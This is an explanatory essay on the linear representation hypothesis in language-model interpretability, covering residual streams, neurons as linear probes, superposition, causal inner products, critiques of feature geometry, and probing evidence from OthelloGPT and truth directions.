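# The linear representation hypothesis and feed-forward neurons as linear probes of a superposed residual stream

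## What are the residual stream, a feed-forward neuron and a linear probe?

The linear representation hypothesis is a conjecture about how neural networks represent information. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a trained network computes between its input and its output. Most recent work on it concerns language models, which take in a text and predict how it continues. These predictions depend on facts such as whether a passage is in French or whether the subject of a sentence is singular, so the model must represent those facts somewhere in the numbers it computes. Stating the hypothesis requires a few technical terms.

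### One token position, from embedding to prediction

Almost every large language model today is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, for each token position through a stack of layers. You can picture this vector as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with d dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

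*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "A report about the Impressionists" to examine why a model continues with "has" rather than "have". The model makes this prediction at the last position, that of "Impressionists". It first looks up that token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector reflects only a plural noun, so "have" would be the natural guess. An attention block then takes a weighted mix of information from this position and the earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. Only attention moves information between positions, so information about the singular subject "report" has to arrive this way. A feed-forward block then computes another vector from the one at this position alone and adds that too. The two blocks make up one layer, and the next layer repeats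 the procedure. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (it multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products). This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Every block adds and none overwrites, so after n layers the vector is a plain sum:

x = e + A₁ + F₁ + A₂ + F₂ + … + Aₙ + Fₙ

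where the A terms are the outputs of the attention blocks and the F terms those of the feed-forward blocks. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one block adds stays available to all later blocks, unless one of them adds its negative. Because the final scoring is linear, the score of "has" splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each block. The split is bookkeeping, though, and no proof of independence. F₁₀ is a function of everything that earlier blocks added, so deleting A₃ would change a good deal more than A₃'s own term.

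Before a block reads the stream, the model normalizes a copy of it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor, which can be folded into the block's weights. The block therefore receives, in effect, the direction of the stream at a fixed length. Below, x stands for this normalized vector wherever a block reads the stream.

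### The feed-forward layer, neuron by neuron

A feed-forward block consists of many small units, the neurons, working side by side. Neuron j has d input weights wⱼ, a constant cⱼ (the bias) and d output weights vⱼ. It computes a single number,

hⱼ = g(wⱼ · x + cⱼ)

and the block adds h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … to the stream, one term per neuron. The function g is the nonlinearity. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU: close to its input when the input is large and positive, close to zero when it is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between.

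With ReLU, a neuron contributes nothing until wⱼ · x exceeds −cⱼ, and above that point it adds its output weights in proportion to the excess. A negative bias therefore works as a threshold. Ferrando and colleagues cite a comparison to a lookup memory, in which the input weights are a key that detects a pattern and the output weights are the value retrieved by a match. They also note that several newer model families, including Llama, omit the biases. Many of these also use gated neurons, which multiply two values read from the stream.

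Neurons cannot each have their own dimension of the residual stream, because a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it.

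### Features, directions and probes

The facts that a model carries along are called features, but the word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to one, though they leaned towards defining a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. In that broad sense, "this text is French" is a feature, and its value z may be 0, 1 or a matter of degree.

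A direction is what remains of an arrow when one ignores its length. A feature has a direction of its own if the model registers it by adding some multiple of one fixed vector a, the feature's representation vector, to the activations. With m features the activation vector is then

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Only this last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. Detecting French in the raw text may take any number of nonlinear steps.

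A linear probe estimates the value of a feature from an activation vector x as b · x, plus a constant if necessary, where b is the probe vector. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers used such probes to recover the state of an Othello board from the residual stream of a model trained only on sequences of moves.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a₁ = (1, 0) stand for "the text is French" and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for "the text is a contract". A French contract with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 has the activation vector

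x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

A probe along the French representation vector gives (1, 0) · (2.6, 0.8) = 2.6, but the true value is 2. The extra 0.6 is interference from the contract feature, whose vector is not perpendicular to the French one. The probe vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) gives the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, whatever the value of z₂, because b₁ is perpendicular to a₂. So the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. But in two dimensions, b₁ is the only vector that is perpendicular to a₂ and gives the correct French value. A third feature would therefore, in general, cause interference again, and a model that stores more features than it has dimensions (called superposition) cannot read all of them without interference.

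A neuron computes wⱼ · x + cⱼ, which has exactly the form of a linear probe. Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples, without changing the model. A neuron's weights, however, are learned when the model itself is trained, and the computed value passes through the activation function g and back into the residual stream.

Someone has to name a feature before fitting a probe for it, but a sparse autoencoder finds directions without named features. It is a second network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers then inspect which texts activate each direction. In the small model Pythia-70M, for example, one direction corresponds to words beginning with "w". Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations along a direction and observing the output. When Anthropic increased the activation of a "Golden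 Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted toward the bridge.

### Which axes mean something

There is good reason to treat the coordinates of the residual stream differently from neurons, although both are numbers one could plot and try to interpret. If we rotate both vectors in the French example by 90 degrees, x becomes (−0.8, 2.6) and b₁ becomes (0.75, 1). All four coordinates change, but the reading, which is the dot product of the two vectors, is still −0.6 + 2.6 = 2.

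Rotating a whole model's residual stream, and its weights to match, leaves its predictions unchanged. Let Q be any rotation of the d-dimensional space, and replace every embedding e by Qe, every set of input weights w by Qw and every set of output weights v by Qv. The stream is now Qx instead of x, but (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x, so each neuron receives the same number as before. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers that use RMSNorm, which commutes with rotation because rotation preserves length. The mean subtraction in LayerNorm depends on the axes, but absorbing it into the preceding weights converts the network to RMSNorm without changing its output.

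Ashkboos and colleagues use this result to shrink models. They rotate the stream until the directions along which it varies least line up with coordinates, then delete those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) instead chooses directions by how strongly each one affects the model's output. After a 30% cut to Llama 3.2 3B, this method gives a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 30, compared with 57 for the older criterion and 12 for the uncut model. How much the stream varies along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the later layers depend on it.

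The hidden activations of a feed-forward layer can't be rotated freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call these axes a privileged basis because the architecture singles them out. Each axis corresponds to one neuron, so it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron represents. The answer may not be simple, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, a polysemantic neuron might become active for both contracts and chess notation.

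The claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is exactly true of what the architecture can compute, but only approximately true of what training produces. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions, and found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that reached extreme values. If features lay along random directions, large values would be spread over all the coordinates. Yet when they rotated every matrix of a model trained with a rotation-neutral normalization, its loss barely changed, and starting the training from a different random seed made a larger difference. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in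 transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for bell-shaped data and grows with the share of extreme values. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is only one small model, but the difference is hard to dismiss. The extreme coordinates appear to be a by-product of the optimizer, and a search for features in the stream has to consider every direction.

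### Word arithmetic and thermometers

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) studies models that assign one fixed vector to each word, and cites the finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen". In general, to answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to the result, excluding a, b and c. Success suggests that the step from "man" to "woman" and the step from "king" to "queen" are roughly the same vector, a gender direction.

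Vector subtraction solves some kinds of analogy much better than others, and the "king" and "queen" example makes it look more general than it is. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) reached 75% on 19,544 analogy questions with their own word vectors. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a larger and better balanced test, with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. GloVe vectors that they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on the new one. The choice of relations probably accounts for much of the drop. In the old test, pairs of capitals and countries made up more than half of the questions about meaning. The new test gives equal weight to synonyms, parts and wholes, and word formation, which the method handles badly. Inflections such as "student" and "students" remain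 comparatively easy. Gladkova and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the vectors lack the relation or that subtraction is the wrong way to extract it.

Probes come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took the activations h of each layer and fitted a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict what the picture showed. Each row of W is a probe vector for one class. They trained the probes separately so that the probes could not influence the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to read.

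In the same paper, Alain and Bengio ran their probes on a small network for handwritten digits before any training, when the weights were still random. Even then, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A good probe score shows that the information is linearly available at that point, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in the space of their activations. The term caught on in machine learning after Elhage, Hume and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues count two new papers with the phrase in that year and 447 in 2025.

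## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims that are easy to confuse. The claims differ in how many features they say have a direction, what one can do with a direction, and whether the model itself uses it. Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the others.

### A sum of directions

In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that we can describe the activations using features that we can understand separately, so the meaning of "French" does not depend on whether the text is also a contract. Linearity means that each feature has a direction. Together they give the previous section's formula, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, which is linear in the feature values but not in the text. So if translation changes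 only the language, translating a contract from English to French should move the activation vector by the same amount and in the same direction as translating a recipe.

Without decomposability, the formula would hold exactly for any list of d numbers, even random ones, because we could call each number a feature and let the aᵢ be the coordinate axes. It makes a substantive claim only if the features are properties that someone could recognize in a text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. They feel that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" is a mixture of two, but they have no definition that guarantees this.

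### All features, or some

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, asked in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) how many features the hypothesis covers. On the weak version, some or many of the features that a network uses have directions. On the strong version, all or the vast majority do. One can write the difference as a remainder:

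x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ + r

The strong version requires r to be negligible. The weak version lets r carry any amount of information about the text, in any format.

A single feature that the model demonstrably uses but does not represent as a direction would refute the claim that all features are linear. Many such features would refute the claim that the vast majority are linear, but no number of them would refute the claim that some are. Possible examples include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Every direction that researchers find supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but even thousands of them provide little evidence for the strong version, because linear methods find linear features and miss the rest.

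Smith also distinguishes both versions from monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction represents something a person can understand in isolation. For example, a network could use one direction to store a counter for an internal loop. This would fit the strong version, but nobody could understand the counter by looking at the texts that activate it. A long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation only if the strong version and monosemanticity both held.

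Smith doubts that they do, and borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess-playing network may move its knights correctly using a patchwork of circuits and heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. In the same comments, Smith was more cautious about the weak version, which Smith had called well supported, and conceded that researchers have clearly shown only that some directions exist and that "some or many" is a bit of a leap from there.

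### Measuring and steering

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identified three notions in the literature of what it means for a concept to have a direction. In the subspace notion, the vectors for any two words that differ only in the concept differ along the same line, so "woman" minus "man" should be parallel to "queen" minus "king". In the measurement notion, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention notion, adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept without changing any other.

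Park and colleagues connect these notions at the output of the model, where x is the final activation vector and each token y has a stored vector u(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(x · u(y)), so in a comparison of two tokens the normalizing sum cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u(queen) − u(king))

Suppose the token vectors in every such pair of female and male tokens differ by a positive multiple of one vector b₁. Then b₁ · x gives the log-odds for each pair, up to that multiple, so the subspace notion implies the measurement notion with b₁ as the probe vector. A probe fitted to labelled texts may not find b₁, which depends only on the token vectors. For example, if the French texts in the data were mostly about men, the probe could pick up that correlation.

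Steering generally requires a different vector from probing. Let the token vectors be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The probe vector for gender is then b₁ = (1, 0) and the one for French is b₂ = (1, 1). Adding b₁ to the activations raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by the same amount, so the output also becomes more French. Adding a₁ = (1, −1) instead raises only the log-odds of "queen" over "king", because a₁ · b₁ = 1 and a₁ · b₂ = 0. Similarly, adding a₂ = (0, 1) makes the output more French without changing the gender.

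Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A steering vector for a concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's probe vector and a zero dot product with the probe vector of every concept that can vary independently of it. They call concepts that can vary independently of each other causally separable. Gender and English-to-French are causally separable because all four combinations exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

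A change of coordinates gives each concept a single arrow for both measuring and steering, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the construction in this form. Each token vector u gets the new coordinates (a₁ · u, a₂ · u), and each activation vector x gets the new coordinates (b₁ · x, b₂ · x). In the example, b₁ and a₁ both become (1, 0), and b₂ and a₂ both become (0, 1). The directions for gender and French, previously 45 degrees apart, are now perpendicular. Every product x · u keeps its value, so the model's predictions do not change. The ordinary dot product in the new coordinates is equivalent to a different inner product in the old ones. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

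We have to choose an inner product because the training objective gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. Training depends on the final vectors only through the predictions, and infinitely many coordinate systems give the same predictions with different angles between the vectors. However, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent can still lead to nearly perpendicular directions for independent concepts.

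Finding a causal inner product directly requires the directions of about d separable concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary so, for example, knowing that the word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads them to an inner product built from the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors. Using it amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching and squeezing it until the token vectors spread equally in all directions.

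### Perpendicular to everything

The strongest objection concerns whitening. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular anyway. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. Whitening pushes the token vectors even further apart. If d were at least as large as the vocabulary, whitening could make them all exactly perpendicular, and even arbitrary categories would then show the predicted geometry.

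They reran the code of a follow-up study on categories that should not have such geometry. The study had reported it for hierarchies like "mammal" and "animal" in the model Gemma-2B. One test set had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words ("toaster", "penguin", "cactus"). Another had emotions, and words for joy would be expected to fall on the negative side of the sadness axis, but they clustered around zero. The nonsense categories produced much the same results as the animals, and so did an untrained matrix of token vectors.

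This objection seems to me decisive against treating perpendicularity as evidence that a model has learned a concept, unless the measured cosines are clearly smaller than chance would produce. It does not affect the theorems, because if the pairs for a concept differ along one line, the log-odds formula follows whatever the angles between concepts are. Random token vectors would not satisfy that condition. But the objection does remove a reason to think that the whitened coordinates are the ones the model itself uses.

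However, the theorems apply only to concepts that show in a single output token and have a counterpart, and it is hard to see which pair of tokens would stand for truthfulness or sycophancy. Even "king" and "queen" are an ambiguous pair, since they may differ in gender or in their rank in a pack of cards. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up that Golechha and colleagues tested, extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

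They do not extend it to earlier layers. The derivation depends on the softmax, which acts on x · u only after the last layer, but most probing and steering experiments find the clearest results around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues link the notions at any layer by showing that adding αv to the activations raises a reading along v by α‖v‖². That is correct, but it only concerns the reading. The softmax links the reading to the model's answer at the last layer, and nothing guarantees such a link ten layers earlier.

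### Storing a feature and retrieving it

Park and colleagues work with directions that one can separate perfectly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask what happens when there are more features than dimensions, and for this they split the hypothesis differently. Let z be the list of all m feature values for a text and f the resulting activation vector. Linear representation means that

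f = Az

where the columns of the matrix A are the representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ. This is the sum formula again. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ with

|bᵢ · f − zᵢ| < ε

for every text in a given set, where ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. Linear representation restricts how the model writes features, and linear accessibility restricts how anyone, including the next layer, can read them.

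Their example has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors overlap. As with French and contracts in the previous section, a probe vector can still read either feature without error if it is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. Each feature's representation vector must be perpendicular to the probe vectors of the others, which is the requirement Park and colleagues derived for steering. The angle between two representation vectors does not matter by itself.

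When there are more features than dimensions, linear probes can no longer read all of them exactly. Suppose three features have the representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each has value 0 or 1, and at most one is active at a time. Linear representation holds by construction, and the activation vector identifies the active feature, since (1, 1) occurs only with the third. But a linear probe's output for (1, 1) is the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe for the third feature that correctly gives 0 for the first two therefore also gives 0 for the third, when it should give 1. The best compromise is the probe (⅓, ⅓), which is off by ⅓ for each of the three features.

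A nonlinear probe can recover the third feature by adding the two coordinates, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero. The result is 1 for the third feature and 0 otherwise, and a single ReLU neuron can compute it. So a model can store features linearly that no linear probe recovers accurately. Garg and colleagues note that earlier work often treated the two claims as equivalent. They cite Elhage and colleagues, who argue that a neuron in the next layer can select any feature that the previous layer represents linearly. In superposition this holds only approximately, because other features interfere. The section on capacity discusses how much interference a given number of features must cause.

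### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims to account for the gap between what a probe can find and what a network uses. The first is about how a representation forms, the step from the text to the activations. The second is about how the representation is used, the step from the activations to the output. For example, a model could represent the language of a text along a direction that no later layer uses. Every probe for French would succeed, but steering along that direction would not change the output.

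They propose to state the hypothesis separately for each case. One fixes a model, a location in it (such as the residual stream after layer 15), a feature with a rule for assigning its value to any text, and a distribution of texts. The feature has a linear representation there if some matrix W and constant c satisfy

E[loss(Wx + c, true value)] ≤ ε

where E is the average over the texts and ε a tolerance chosen beforehand. The model uses this representation if a specified edit of x, such as adding a vector, changes the output in the way a real change of the feature would.

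The condition is looser than linear accessibility in one respect. Garg and colleagues require a small error on every text in the set, while Lee and colleagues require only a small average error, so a probe that fails badly on rare texts can still pass. Anyone who applies the definition also has to set ε well below the error rate of guessing. If 95% of the texts are in English, a probe that ignores the activations and always answers "English" has an error rate of 5%, and the definition permits such a probe because W may be zero.

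### Which differences count

People who use the same word can also disagree about what a direction is. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask when two sets of activations count as the same representation in different coordinates. The group in the title is a set of coordinate changes that one can combine and undo. Choosing a group means deciding which changes make no difference to the representation, and Yao and colleagues argue that this choice differs between versions of the hypothesis.

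Suppose we rewrite all activations as x′ = Cx + t, where C is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector. A feature understood as a displacement v, the step from one activation vector to another, becomes Cv. A probe vector b must become C⁻ᵀb (the inverse of C, transposed) to give the same readings up to an added constant. In the sum formula, each aᵢ becomes Caᵢ, and t becomes part of a constant term. A feature that needs a plane instead of a line, such as a circular one, still needs a plane, though generally a different one.

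Displacements and probes are both lists of d numbers, but the cosine between them depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose the displacement and the probe vector are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the displacement becomes (2, 1), and the probe vector must become (0.5, 1) to keep every reading the same. The cosine is now 0.8. Saying that a probe and a steering vector point the same way therefore requires choosing an inner product, and the causal inner product is one such choice.

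Some of these coordinate changes matter in practice. Attention uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to determine how much one position draws on another. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose, these products and the model's behaviour stay the same, but the angles between the keys can change. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could delete the keys of different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. The problem is milder in the residual stream because the rotations described in the previous section preserve angles.

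Yao and colleagues also find such switches within single studies. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests and called it the refusal direction. In one experiment they added this vector to the activations at its full length, and in another they removed the component of the activations along the vector's line. The vector's length matters only in the first experiment. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues accept both results. They object that the conclusion, a single refusal direction, combines two claims about different objects, a vector and a line.

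Yao and colleagues accept that the angles and lengths in a trained model's weights are facts about that model, but add that we can't assume they hold for other models until someone has checked that they recur across training runs. For some properties, a proof can replace part of this checking. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Whether a model has such a property then depends on its output probabilities, whatever coordinates it uses.

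### Can the hypothesis fail?

Lee and colleagues doubt that the hypothesis, as most papers use it, is a scientific hypothesis. Most papers rely on the weak version, which claims only that some features have directions. Whenever a feature turns out to have none, a defender can answer, in Lee and colleagues' words, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Evidence is also hard to accumulate over time. Physicists can study the same universe for centuries, but a language model is obsolete in a few years, and its successor may not store French in the same way.

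The strong version can also be defended against counterexamples by redefining what counts as a feature. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, one can call the circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates two features, each with its own direction, so that the representation counts as linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of nonlinear representations can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". In the discussion under the post, Smith says that people commonly retreat to a vaguer definition of "feature".

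The sum formula can also fit any set of activations if the number of features is unlimited, because each text in the data can have its own direction. Smith gives a less extreme case. If a model stores three colours and three shapes, six directions describe it, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. It would then reconstruct the activations well but misrepresent how the model works.

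Yet redefining a feature after a failure can be legitimate. Linear probes on the Othello model reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when researchers trained them to identify black and white pieces, but 99% when the targets were the current player's pieces and the opponent's. A rule against revising features would have prevented this discovery about the model. I think the revision is justified because it makes predictions that could have failed. A probe for "mine" and "yours" has to work on games it was not fitted to, and editing the activations along its direction should change which moves the model predicts as legal.

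Lee and colleagues' formulation makes each claim refutable but narrow. The claim "Layer 15 of this model represents the language of news articles linearly" can be false, but even if true, it would not justify using a sparse autoencoder on another model, or on the same model's representation of legal reasoning. Many papers cite the hypothesis to justify such uses, which requires something closer to the strong version. To support that version, researchers would have to list features in advance, without regard to how easily a probe finds them, and report what share pass the test for linear representation.

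Smith suggests a different test. If a model's activations were built from a definite set of directions, sparse autoencoders should converge on that set once they are wide enough and well tuned, perhaps with a visible jump in performance. At the time, Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

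## What is the evidence that features are linear, and why would training make them so?

Most of the evidence for linear features comes from probing and steering. Researchers have used both methods on the Othello model from the previous sections, and the results show how much the conclusion about linearity depends on the choice of feature.

### The Othello board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses between itself and another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves from Othello games. It has eight layers, 512 dimensions and one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. Its only task was to predict legal next moves, and its training data included neither the rules nor a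 picture of the board.

Li and colleagues then tried to recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Two-layer nonlinear probes did this well but linear probes did it poorly, so the board seemed to be represented nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model, but instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. They tested their probes on 1,000 new games. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at five of the eight points they measured, from early to late in the network.

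| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Linear, untrained network | 37.0 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

For comparison, always naming the most common state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

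The rules of Othello treat both colours alike, so a player can find the legal moves by knowing only which discs are their own and which are their opponent's. Suppose the model stores the owner of a disc as s (1 for the player to move, −1 for the opponent) and the colour of the player to move as t (1 for black, −1 for white), each along its own direction. A disc is then black if s × t = 1. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum ps + qt + r. Its readings for the two kinds of black disc (s = t = 1 and s = t = −1) add up to 2r, and so do its readings for the two kinds of white disc, so it can't give both kinds of black disc a higher reading than both kinds of white disc. A nonlinear probe can separate the colours because it can approximate the product s × t.

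The plateau at 75% fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, slightly less than half of the squares are empty, and empty squares have the same label in both schemes. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 73% accurate.

So the same activations counted as evidence against linearity in 2022 and for it in 2023. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The network represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which Newton's law requires. A failed linear probe shows that the feature has no direction under the chosen labels, but the model may still store the same information as directions for other features.

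A second study of the model, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%. It also reports that the linear probe works on a single-layer version of OthelloGPT.

High accuracy does not show that the model uses these directions, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations. They added the "mine" vector for a square to the residual stream to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. They then compared the model's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activations over several rounds of optimization. Adding the "empty" vector to erase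 a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Even in this model, the board directions do not fully explain how it finds legal moves. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice when few empty squares are left. Editing the board still works in the endgame, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

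### Places, sentiment and truth

In Othello, researchers can check a probe against the known board, but for a language model they have to choose properties whose values they can check. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the early results. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2 and Pythia linearly represent the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. These features are demanding because a probe has to put many values in the right order along one line instead of separating two groups. Tigges and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models that represents the sentiment of film reviews.

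Researchers have studied truth more closely, partly because a reliable truth direction could serve as a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that truth probes generalize to new topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that some earlier, nonlinear classifiers failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated such tests at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

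In the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B, these probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked nearly all false statements above the true ones. An uninformative probe would have scored 0.5, so these probes had detected a real feature other than truth. A direction for whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. Probes trained on plain statements also worked for negated ones only in the middle layers.

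The loss of accuracy depends on how similar the direction is in the two settings. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula for it. Let u be the displacement from false to true statements in the new setting and α the cosine between u and the corresponding displacement in the old setting. If the readings in the new setting are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, a probe along the old displacement has an error rate of about

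Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the threshold is halfway between the new groups. With ‖u‖ = 4σ, the error rate is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 0 and 98% for α = −1. The early layers of Llama 3.1 come close to the last case.

Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, one for truth itself and one whose sign flips under negation. Poulis and colleagues agree that both directions matter at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues examined, where each explains about a third of the truth-related variance. But at layer 7 the flipping direction explains 38% and the general one about 10%, while in the middle layers the general one explains more. The two-dimensional account therefore appears to describe only one stage of the computation.

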